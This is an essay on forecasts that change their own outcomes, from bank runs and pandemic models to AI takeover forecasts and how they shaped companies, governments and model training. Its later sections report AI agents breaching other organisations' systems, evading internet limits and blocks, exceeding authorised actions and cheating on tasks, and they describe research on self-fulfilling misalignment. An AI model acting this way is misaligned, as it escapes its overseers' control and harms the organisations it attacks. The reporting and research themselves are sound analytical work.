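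Continuity doesn't guarantee only one consistent forecast, though. If depositors panicked gradually, so that the risk rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 as the forecast went from 0.45 to 0.55, forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would all be consistent.

How realistic the condition is depends on who is reacting. People come in whole numbers, so no real reaction is perfectly continuous, but in a town of 10,000 one more person staying at home hardly changes the risk to the hospital, and a forecaster who treated the reaction as continuous would be off by a trivial amount. Large jumps are likelier when one person or a small group decides for everyone, as the council does, or the committee in *AI 2027*. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that such jumps are also common in schools, where counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted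 scores fall below a fixed line.

Simon studied elections, in which a forecast could help or hurt the leading candidate. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards whoever is ahead, and the underdog effect, in which they move towards whoever is behind. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found a bandwagon effect but no underdog effect. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point above 50% in a published forecast gains her another 0.2 points. If a pollster publishes 54%, she will get 54.8%, but if the pollster allows for the effect and publishes 55%, she will get exactly 55%.

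Later work suggested that the 1954 result was both fairly general and rather fragile. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that in most cases where a public forecast defeats itself, at least one other forecast would have been correct. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of markets under uncertainty and found that, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

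Perdomo found a way around the jumps by randomizing the forecast. The flood forecaster could toss a coin each year to decide whether to publish 0.49 or 0.51. Over many years her average forecast would be 0.5, and so would the average risk, because the council would repair the wall about half the time. Someone who treated 0.49 and 0.51 as the same figure would find nothing wrong with her record. But each year her forecast would be wrong by 0.31, and it wouldn't help residents decide whether to move their furniture upstairs.

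### Finding a consistent forecast

Proving that a consistent forecast exists is easier than finding it, because the forecaster doesn't usually know the reaction function. But she could correct her forecast each winter by publishing the previous winter's actual risk. If the hospital forecaster publishes 0.6 and the actual risk turns out to be 0.3, she publishes 0.3 the next winter, when the risk is 0.45. She then publishes 0.45, and the risk is 0.375. When she publishes 0.375, the risk is 0.4125. Her forecasts get steadily closer to 0.4, since every error is half the size of the last. This assumes that she can measure the risk each year, which in practice would take many similar towns.

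Her method fails if people react more strongly. Suppose the risk is 1 − 1.5f, or zero if that is negative. The only consistent forecast is still 0.4, but if she starts at 0.5, her later forecasts are 0.25, 0.625, 0.0625 and about 0.91. After that she alternates forever between 0, which makes the hospital certain to run out of beds, and 1, which makes it certain not to.

Companies do something similar when they retrain a predictive model on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning, using "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome being predicted. One of its examples is a bank that estimates each applicant's risk of defaulting on a loan and charges risky applicants a higher interest rate. Suppose one in ten members of some group would default at an ordinary rate. If the bank wrongly estimates two in ten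 and charges the group more, the larger payments may raise the true figure to two in ten. If that happens, the bank's next batch of data will match its estimate, just as the locked doors made the rumour about the Last National Bank come true.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining reaches such a model under certain conditions, mainly that small changes to the model don't change people's behaviour too much. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never reach one.

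A stable model may not be the best one overall. If the bank charged less, it might discover that it had been overestimating the risk, but the data it collects at the higher rate gives it no reason to try. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers.

By 2025 Perdomo had proved that forecasters who randomise can find accurate predictions efficiently, even when people's reactions to a forecast change abruptly. However, his method has to learn from many cases, and its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number. A lender or a school district has plenty of cases, but someone forecasting a single war or pandemic has none to learn from and must guess how people will react.

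### Choosing between accurate forecasts

The forecaster who studies the bank can publish 0.2 or 0.8 as the probability that it fails and be right either way. If she did this for 100 similar banks, about 20 would fail in the first case and about 80 in the second. She can't say that she is only reporting the risk, because the risk depends on what she publishes. Even if she cares only about accuracy, her choice makes a difference of about 60 failures, and accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either forecast.

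The usual ways of scoring forecasts won't help her. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.2 has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, and a forecast of 0.8 has the same. If a run raised the chance of failure to 0.95, a forecast of 0.95 would have an expected score of about 0.05. A forecaster who wanted to win a contest would then have a reason to publish the forecast that causes the run.

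Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this steering. They distinguish it from learning, which means fitting predictions to the world as it is. A forecaster who influences her subject can improve her score either way, and no one can tell from the score which she did.

To choose, she needs a view about which outcome is better. If the bank is honest, nearly everyone would want her to publish 0.2, but that is still a value judgement. The choice is harder if the event is the collapse of a fixed exchange rate, which exporters might welcome and people with savings would dread. Heather Douglas's objection to wishful thinking doesn't apply, because the forecaster isn't using her wishes as evidence. Whichever number she publishes will be accurate once people have read it. She can't avoid the choice by saying nothing, because the depositors will then act on whatever else they have heard. She could state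 both risks and what the depositors would have to do to bring each about, but they would react to that statement too.

The hospital forecaster has a different problem, because her only accurate forecast isn't the one that protects the most people. Publishing 0.4 leaves the risk at 0.4, whereas publishing 1 would cut it to 0.1. Exaggerating might work for a single winter, but the reaction function describes people who believe the forecast. If she declared disaster certain every year and the hospital ran out of beds about once in ten years, people would stop believing her, and her honest warnings would have less effect too.

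Sometimes a government can change how people react to a forecast. Merton's example is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which guarantees savings in American banks. Depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to run, so in the bank example the risk would stay near 0.2 whatever anyone published, and 0.2 would be the only consistent forecast. Merton reports that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended business in the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929, but only 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress created the corporation. Insurance doesn't explain the whole fall, because Congress passed other banking laws in the same period and many of the weakest banks had already gone. But the fall was very large, and it did not depend on anyone persuading depositors to be calm.

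### Warnings that people act on

In March 2020 the Covid-19 Response Team at Imperial College London published a model of the pandemic. The team estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the virus. A week later the prime minister ordered people to stay at home. Far fewer than 510,000 people died of Covid in Britain that year, and some critics treated the gap as proof that the modellers had been wrong.

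van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, consider how the Imperial model may have affected the epidemic it described. They suggest that it may have influenced the advice scientists gave, the policies governments chose, and how individuals behaved. They argue that such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic but can also make it successful in another sense, by changing the epidemic's course.

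The figure of 510,000 deaths was conditional on an unchecked epidemic, which did not happen, so the actual death toll can't show directly whether the forecast was right. Three things could explain why fewer people died. People may have changed their behaviour because of the model. They may have changed it for other reasons, such as the news of overwhelmed hospitals in Italy, and many were staying at home before the law required it. Or the modellers may have overestimated how many people an unchecked epidemic would kill. The death toll alone can't show how much each of these contributed. Even if the lockdown saved lives, the model deserves credit only if the government would otherwise have acted later or less strictly.

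A similar difficulty arose in a smaller case the same year. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), models by two researchers in Illinois, Goldenfeld and Maslov, helped prompt their university to close its campus quickly that spring. The press praised their work, and the state governor's office began using their results. Confidence was high in the new model their team built to guide the reopening. But the closure had not tested the earlier models, because nobody could see how many students would have fallen ill if the campus had stayed open.

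Suppose a forecaster warns a town of a disaster in the coming year, and an observer thinks the danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If the danger is real, the chance of disaster is 80% when the town does nothing and 10% when it takes precautions. If it is imaginary, the chance is 1% either way. The year passes without a disaster.

| What the town did | Chance of a quiet year if the danger was real | Chance of a quiet year if it was imaginary | Chance that the danger was real, given a quiet year |
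|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 99% | About 17% |
| Took precautions | 90% | 99% | About 48% |

If the town ignored the warning, a quiet year is strong evidence of a false alarm, and the observer should lower her estimate from 50% to about 17%, but she should barely change it if the town acted. The better the precautions work, the less she learns from a quiet year, and if they cut the risk to 1%, she learns nothing.

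People who remember only that the forecaster predicted a disaster and none came will tend to conclude that she was wrong. A town that reasons this way may drop the precautions that had been protecting it. But a forecaster who really was wrong can use the same uncertainty to claim that disaster would have struck if nobody had listened to her. She can cite the undamaged town as proof that she was right, just as Merton's rumour-monger could cite the ruined bank.

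A disaster would be much stronger evidence. If one struck despite the precautions, the observer should raise her probability that the danger was real from 50% to about 91%, because such a disaster is ten times as likely if the danger was real as if it was imaginary.

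## Effects of takeover forecasts on companies, governments and AI models

Like the depositors in Merton's story, some readers of a forecast that AI will take over can affect whether it comes true. Company executives might speed up AI development or slow it down. Officials and the public might decide that nothing can be done. The forecasts might even change how AI models behave, because developers train them on text from the internet, which includes the forecasts. The evidence for these effects ranges from one politician's remarks to controlled experiments on models.

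### Whether forecasts encourage a race

In an interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo said he feared that AI companies might show *AI 2027* to investors to raise money and go faster. He also feared they might use it to excuse cutting corners on safety, by arguing that China or a less careful company would otherwise get there first. He said this kept him up at night "a bit", but he had published anyway because he thought companies that want to hurry will find some justification, so his story makes little difference to their fundraising or behaviour. He also thought the benefits of getting people to think about where AI is heading far outweighed the harm.

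His first reason is plausible for the companies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors noted in their introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Kokotajlo told Sun it was an open secret that many people at these companies expected something like *AI 2027* to happen. A company also doesn't need a story in which AI kills nearly everyone if it can offer investors a more attractive one. According to Dave Karpf, a long-time critic of technology executives' manifestos, Anthropic was preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public while claiming a potential market of $30 trillion (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

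The effect on people who weren't already racing is harder to dismiss. *AI 2027* claims that powerful AI may arrive soon, which encourages racing, and that it may be very dangerous, which discourages it. Suppose a company could spend four months on extra safety work. In this example, with invented numbers, coming first is worth 80 more to the company than coming second, and it would lose 1,000 in a disaster.

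| What the company believes about powerful AI | Chance that the delay costs it first place | Expected cost of the delay | Fall in the chance of disaster | Expected benefit of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far off, moderately dangerous | 10% | 8 | 2 points | 20 |
| Near, moderately dangerous | 60% | 48 | 2 points | 20 |
| Near, very dangerous | 60% | 48 | 6 points | 60 |

If the company thinks powerful AI is far off, it should do the safety work, because the leading company will probably change several times before then. If a forecast persuades it only that powerful AI is near, it should skip the work. If the forecast also persuades it that AI is very dangerous, it should do the work. Someone who believes the date in *AI 2027* but not the danger may therefore be more inclined to race than someone who has never heard of it. Even a company that believes both may skip the work if it expects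 a rival to cause the disaster anyway. If that expectation halved the benefit of the work from 60 to 30, the benefit would be less than the 48 lost through delay.

Research on the rhetoric of racing mostly supports the idea that forecasts could have this effect, but has not measured it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace a similar idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

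Fisher and Severini analyse ideas and present no data on what companies did. Their argument is mainly about people who are certain that AGI is coming, so it applies less to Kokotajlo than to readers who remember the date in his story but forget the odds.

During the Cold War, a forecast contributed to an arms race. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The forecast made a large build-up easier to justify, though the United States also had other reasons for building the missiles.

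Vice President Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI run by China). He doubted that holding back would achieve much, as a company might if it expected a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

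Some critics think Vance's answer shows that the story backfired, because much of its plot is about competition with a Chinese company and a politician may remember that better than the misaligned AI. Others reply that Washington had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade, so a vice president's willingness even to consider a pause was a success for the story. The interview can't settle this, because it doesn't show what Vance would have said without reading the story.

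### Whether forecasts make people give up

Saffron Huang, a researcher on Anthropic's societal impacts team, criticised *AI 2027* on social media soon after it came out, and said more in a Reboot podcast, *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She wrote that trying to predict AI's outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought *AI 2027* made the near future look basically inevitable by stressing its authors' credentials as forecasters and telling a coherent story with smooth curves. The authors wrote in a footnote that they hoped none of it would happen.

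Huang also objected that the story hides the points at which people could change its course. In the story, she said, companies replace workers with AI almost automatically, although real managers don't do this as soon as research shows that a model is good enough. She found even the committee's vote discouraging, because the difference between 6–4 and 4–6 is two people changing their minds, and it decides whether humanity dies out or spreads across the galaxy. She thought AI 2027 underrated coordination between institutions, which is central to climate policy. AI 2027 described its slowdown ending as relying partly on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles".

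She would have preferred the team to explain what drives AI progress and how people could change its direction. She and her interviewer also liked the idea of an interactive version in which readers could explore the results of different decisions, as players could in the team's tabletop exercises.

Kokotajlo replied to Huang online, and she summarised his answers for Reboot. He said he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but doubted that the team had that much influence. The team would publish a positive vision and recommendations later, which he thought would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also believed there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to act privately. Huang agreed that this made some sense, but thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence. She asked why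 the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast and the advice together. The full advice came fifteen months after the forecast.

Kokotajlo's comparison to a bus heading for a cliff is also a response to people who think he should have kept quiet. He said he would feel silly telling everyone about the cliff but asking them not to discuss it in case the driver accelerated. That is a good reason to warn the passengers, but it doesn't address Huang's request that the warning include what they could do to stop the bus.

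Research on frightening messages supports part of her argument. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally moved attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and the paper found no circumstances in which they backfired. They worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger. Most of the studies concerned personal risks, though, and people can quit smoking more easily than they can stop an AI company. The findings suggest that leaving out such advice weakened *AI 2027* as a warning, but not that publishing it made readers passive. Huang's own evidence that the story discouraged people was a friend in AI safety who had found it depressing.

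A high probability of disaster can also be discouraging because it doesn't show how much difference people can make. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a takeover at 70%. She may think it is 70% whatever governments do, or she may think it is 90% if they do nothing and 10% if they act, with a 75% chance that they will do nothing (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%). Someone who hears only the 70% can't tell whether trying to persuade governments to act is a waste of time, as in the first case, or probably the most useful thing anyone can do, as in the second.

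Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what people do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This view is encouraging, but also convenient for someone whose company builds AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe that careful work can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy (Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Even if the risk depends on people's choices, it could remain unacceptably high after any one company has made the best choice it can.

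### Whether forecasts led anyone to slow down

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed some of their work. The companies mostly attributed this to things their AI systems had already done. If the takeover forecasts were a cause, they may have begun to make themselves less likely to come true, as Kokotajlo hoped.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28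 August.

OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's report traced the pause to an agent that had got round the limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press instead connected it with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

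Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July, when it said its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that its staff had set up wrongly. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external security evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The halted evaluations were the same kind of testing that had gone wrong, which suggests that the breaches were the reason for the halt.

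OpenAI based two decisions on assessments of its own models rather than on a scenario about 2027. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the most dangerous level on its scale of hacking ability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. In September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Both assessments resemble forecasts, because they were judgements about what a model might do if OpenAI used or released it.

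*AI 2027* said that a successful slowdown would probably need "rude awakenings", and the summer's incidents fit that description. The forecast may also have affected how people interpreted the incidents. An engineer who has never thought about AI escaping control might see a break-in as a badly configured test, fix it and carry on, while a colleague who has read a takeover story might see it as an early sign of something much worse. The pauses alone don't show how much the companies were reacting to the incidents and how much to fears that people there already had.

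Amodei called for slower AI development in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. He also wrote that AI across the industry was already beginning to improve itself, and that commercial competition could worsen the danger. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

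Karpf agrees that competition is dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially under the guidance of a company he thinks is winning. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that in an unpublished scenario from his time at OpenAI, he expected companies a few months behind to start demanding regulation because they would no longer benefit from a free race. If Karpf is right about who was ahead, that motive doesn't explain Amodei's call. But the leader might have a different selfish reason, since rules that slow everyone down could protect its lead.

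The clearest case of a company slowing down in response to anticipated risks is Anthropic's delay in training its next model. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. He said no security incident had caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to join them.

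Forecasters had become much more worried shortly before this. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. On 10 November members of Kokotajlo's team calculated that, if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean roughly that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

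Amodei's second essay came less than three weeks after the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. The November forecasts may have made him more worried or made it easier to persuade colleagues, but they didn't give him the idea of slowing down. He had already called for a slower pace in September, and he writes that he began working on AI's risks as early as 2016. Lifland and colleagues also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow progress substantially, so their forecast would no longer apply if the response were large enough.

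So far the response has been modest. OpenAI and Anthropic went on releasing their most advanced models and said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors, but InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

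Amodei also continues to reject a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and argues that a larger American lead would let companies be more careful. Vance had cited the same competition as a reason to doubt that a pause would work, but someone who shares Amodei's fears can use it to argue for slowing down, provided that China slows down more.

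President Trump has used the AI race to argue against restrictions. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September that he had promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". InfoCom reports that he has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules. Still, he signed a voluntary safety agreement with the leading companies at the end of September. Amodei welcomed it, but warned that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

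In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's more moderate proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Of the officials whose responses are public, those with the most power over policy seem to have taken the AI race more seriously than the risk of an AI takeover.

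### Whether AI models learn from the forecasts

Sun asked Kokotajlo whether a model trained on *AI 2027* might learn that taking over is what AI systems do. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, and in doing so learns how many kinds of characters behave, including fictional robots. In post-training, developers reward the behaviour they want, such as honest and helpful answers. Some researchers worry that a pretrained model told that it is an AI assistant will partly imitate the AI systems described in its training data. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

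Alexander Turner, who studies the problem at Google DeepMind, called it "pretty hypothetical" but thought the mechanism was probably real, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. He noticed that many kinds of misbehaviour in models closely match earlier descriptions online. This may be because the models learned from the descriptions, or because the writers correctly predicted what would go wrong. To find out which, researchers have to change what a model reads and keep everything else as similar as possible.

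Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this by comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights each, trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) apiece. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of banned terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhumans. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly when the stakes were high in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The documents included imitation research papers, news articles and science fiction.

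The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. One scenario puts the model in Agent-4's position. It is designing its successor and must choose between the goals its developers specified and its own.

The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

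| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The results suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes a model more likely to choose the misaligned action, since removing it cut the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, not just frightening stories, so the drop doesn't show how much of the effect came from those stories. Adding documents about bad AI raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others, while adding documents about good AI lowered it by more than 30 points on both.

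Post-training reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained only on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with documents about good AI. The model pretrained with documents about badly behaved AI did better after post-training than the one pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They found that some other ways of adding the bad documents later in pretraining did more lasting harm.

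The models were small and far less capable than the best ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. Choosing between two written actions is also much easier than deceiving a company over months. The post-training was simpler than what leading companies use, and its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing AI, so better post-training might remove more of the difference.

The experiment gives little reason to think that publishing *AI 2027* made models noticeably worse. Its documents about badly behaved AI contained about 5.5 billion tokens, so a story of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 110,000 times to take up as much of the training data. Even a popular story probably isn't copied and discussed that much. The evidence gives more reason to worry about the combined effect of everything people write about AI.

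Before Tice and colleagues published their results, the AI Futures Project argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. For example, Claude seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care less about it. The team expected post-training to matter even more as companies trained models on hard problems with checkable answers. They thought this training could teach a model to care about success above everything else, even if it had never read stories about bad AI. They cited an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file against instructions and then looked for ways around the company's attempts to block it.

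The team also discussed an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheated on its tasks. Claude became more likely to cheat, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed almost all of the effect.

The results of Tice and colleagues support two of the team's other arguments, that its story was a drop in the ocean and that if bad stories make AI worse, good ones should make it better. The idea that post-training will mostly override what a model has read looks weaker, because the 34% and 9% figures came from models with identical post-training. A commenter on the post suggested that a model might fall back on characters from its pretraining when it meets a situation unlike anything in its post-training. An opportunity to take over would probably be such a situation, and developers can't easily rehearse it.

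In a footnote, the AI 2027 team acknowledged that its story might matter more than others if it proved eerily accurate, because an AI might then identify with the AI in the story instead of with the Terminator. The team didn't expect to be that accurate. In November 2026, some of its members estimated that AI's contribution to progress was running ahead of the story. This makes the possibility slightly less remote, though a model would presumably need to recognise much more than a match in speed to think the story was about itself.

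Kokotajlo told Sun more bluntly that if an AI would take over because its developers forgot to remove some frightening stories from its training data, they understand so little about what they are doing that something else would probably go wrong anyway. He compared it to finding raccoons in a rocket's machinery, where someone should take them out but the astronauts still shouldn't board.

This is a good reason not to trust such a system, but it doesn't show that the stories are harmless. Kokotajlo expects companies to cut corners, so they may well deploy a system he wouldn't trust, and that system would be safer if it hadn't been trained on the stories. Developers can also reduce this risk fairly easily. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about good AI only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made misaligned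 choices 15.2% of the time with the late addition, against 13.2% with documents added throughout. The extra documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

According to the LessWrong post *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment*, Aaron Silverbook received $5,000 to produce about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. The person who described the grant had helped to write the AI Futures Project's sceptical post. Tice and colleagues thank Silverbook and his team for hundreds of thousands of stories, which they used in some experiments.

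## Effects of the normal-technology forecast on regulation and caution

Forecasts of slow change can affect their own outcome too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, partly because regulators, courts and cautious managers hold it back. Some of those people have read their essay or seen its argument in a newspaper, and may hold AI back either more or less than they otherwise would.

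### The limits that people enforce

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, since better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much driving developers could add at each step. Cruise expanded aggressively and had its licence revoked, and they think this is a large part of why it fell behind Waymo, its more cautious rival.

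Such limits sometimes come only after something has gone wrong. In the 2010 "flash crash", American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A forecast that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences therefore assumes that regulators will keep noticing new dangers and acting on them.

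Liability also slows adoption, because a hospital that might have to pay for a missed diagnosis has a reason to test a tool for longer. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it is often unclear who caused a harm. Firms' reluctance to trust unreliable systems may be the easiest limit to lose, because it can fade without anyone deciding to drop it. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Barr mentions evidence that some workers use AI tools without their managers' knowledge.

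### How the forecast could change the pace

An official who regards AI as an ordinary product may demand the same evidence for a diagnostic program as for any other medical device. This would keep AI's spread slow and help the forecast come true.

An official might take "normal" to mean "not urgent" and cut the regulator's staff. If the law requires approval before sale, fewer reviewers mean a longer queue, so AI spreads more slowly. If inspectors check products only after firms start selling them, staff cuts let AI spread faster. Complacency therefore undermines the forecast of slow adoption only in the second case, and even then a bad accident could cause a backlash. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that public reaction to nuclear accidents severely held back nuclear power in many countries.

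A government could also follow the essay's advice and help AI spread. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2000 American law that helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures legally valid. Such help can speed up diffusion considerably, but the process can still be slow. About one in ten American farms had electricity in the mid-1930s, when the federal government began lending money for rural power lines, and around nine in ten had it by the early 1950s.

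How much this matters depends on whether the obstacles come one after another or at the same time. Suppose a hypothetical hospital tool needs ten years of testing to satisfy regulators, and hospitals need fifteen years to reorganise their work around it. Government help could cut the reorganisation to six years.

| What the government does | Years to wide use if hospitals reorganise after testing | Years to wide use if they do both at once |
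|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rules and gives no help | 25 | 15 |
| Drops the testing rules | 15 | 15 |
| Keeps the rules and helps hospitals reorganise | 16 | 10 |
| Drops the rules and helps hospitals reorganise | 6 | 6 |

If hospitals can reorganise during testing, dropping the testing rules doesn't speed up adoption at first, because reorganising takes longer than testing. Once the government has helped hospitals reorganise faster, adoption takes ten years with the rules and six without them. A government that takes Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on diffusion therefore makes their forecast depend more heavily on the safety limits. They call the trade-off between regulation and diffusion a false one, and good rules can both limit risk and help diffusion. But a minister who is pleased with fast adoption may come to see the remaining rules as the obstacle.

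### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act, one of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, places strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring. When they published the essay, those duties were not due to apply until August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

An amending law took effect in July 2026, days before the first of these dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that the law delayed the first set of duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a postponement in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that firms needed were late and several member states had not yet named enforcement authorities.

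Neither reason depends on AI spreading slowly. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had even taken the opposite view in a budget speech in May 2025, saying that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, instead of around 2050 as once thought. Someone who expected slow change could still have supported the delay, because a year matters little if the effects take decades. Many officials and legislators negotiated the change, and the Commission's stated reasons don't show whether any of them argued this way.

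Fear of falling behind was another motive, and it predates the essay. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on how governments should prepare for AI, quotes Mario Draghi's 2024 review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to close its innovation gap with America and China. In Business Standard's *It will be reasonable to go slow on AI regulations*, Jules Polonetsky, who runs the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, said Europeans feared they had overregulated AI. He thought governments that "went quickly and went hard" now wanted to retreat, and he also mentioned a proposed amendment to South Korea's privacy law.

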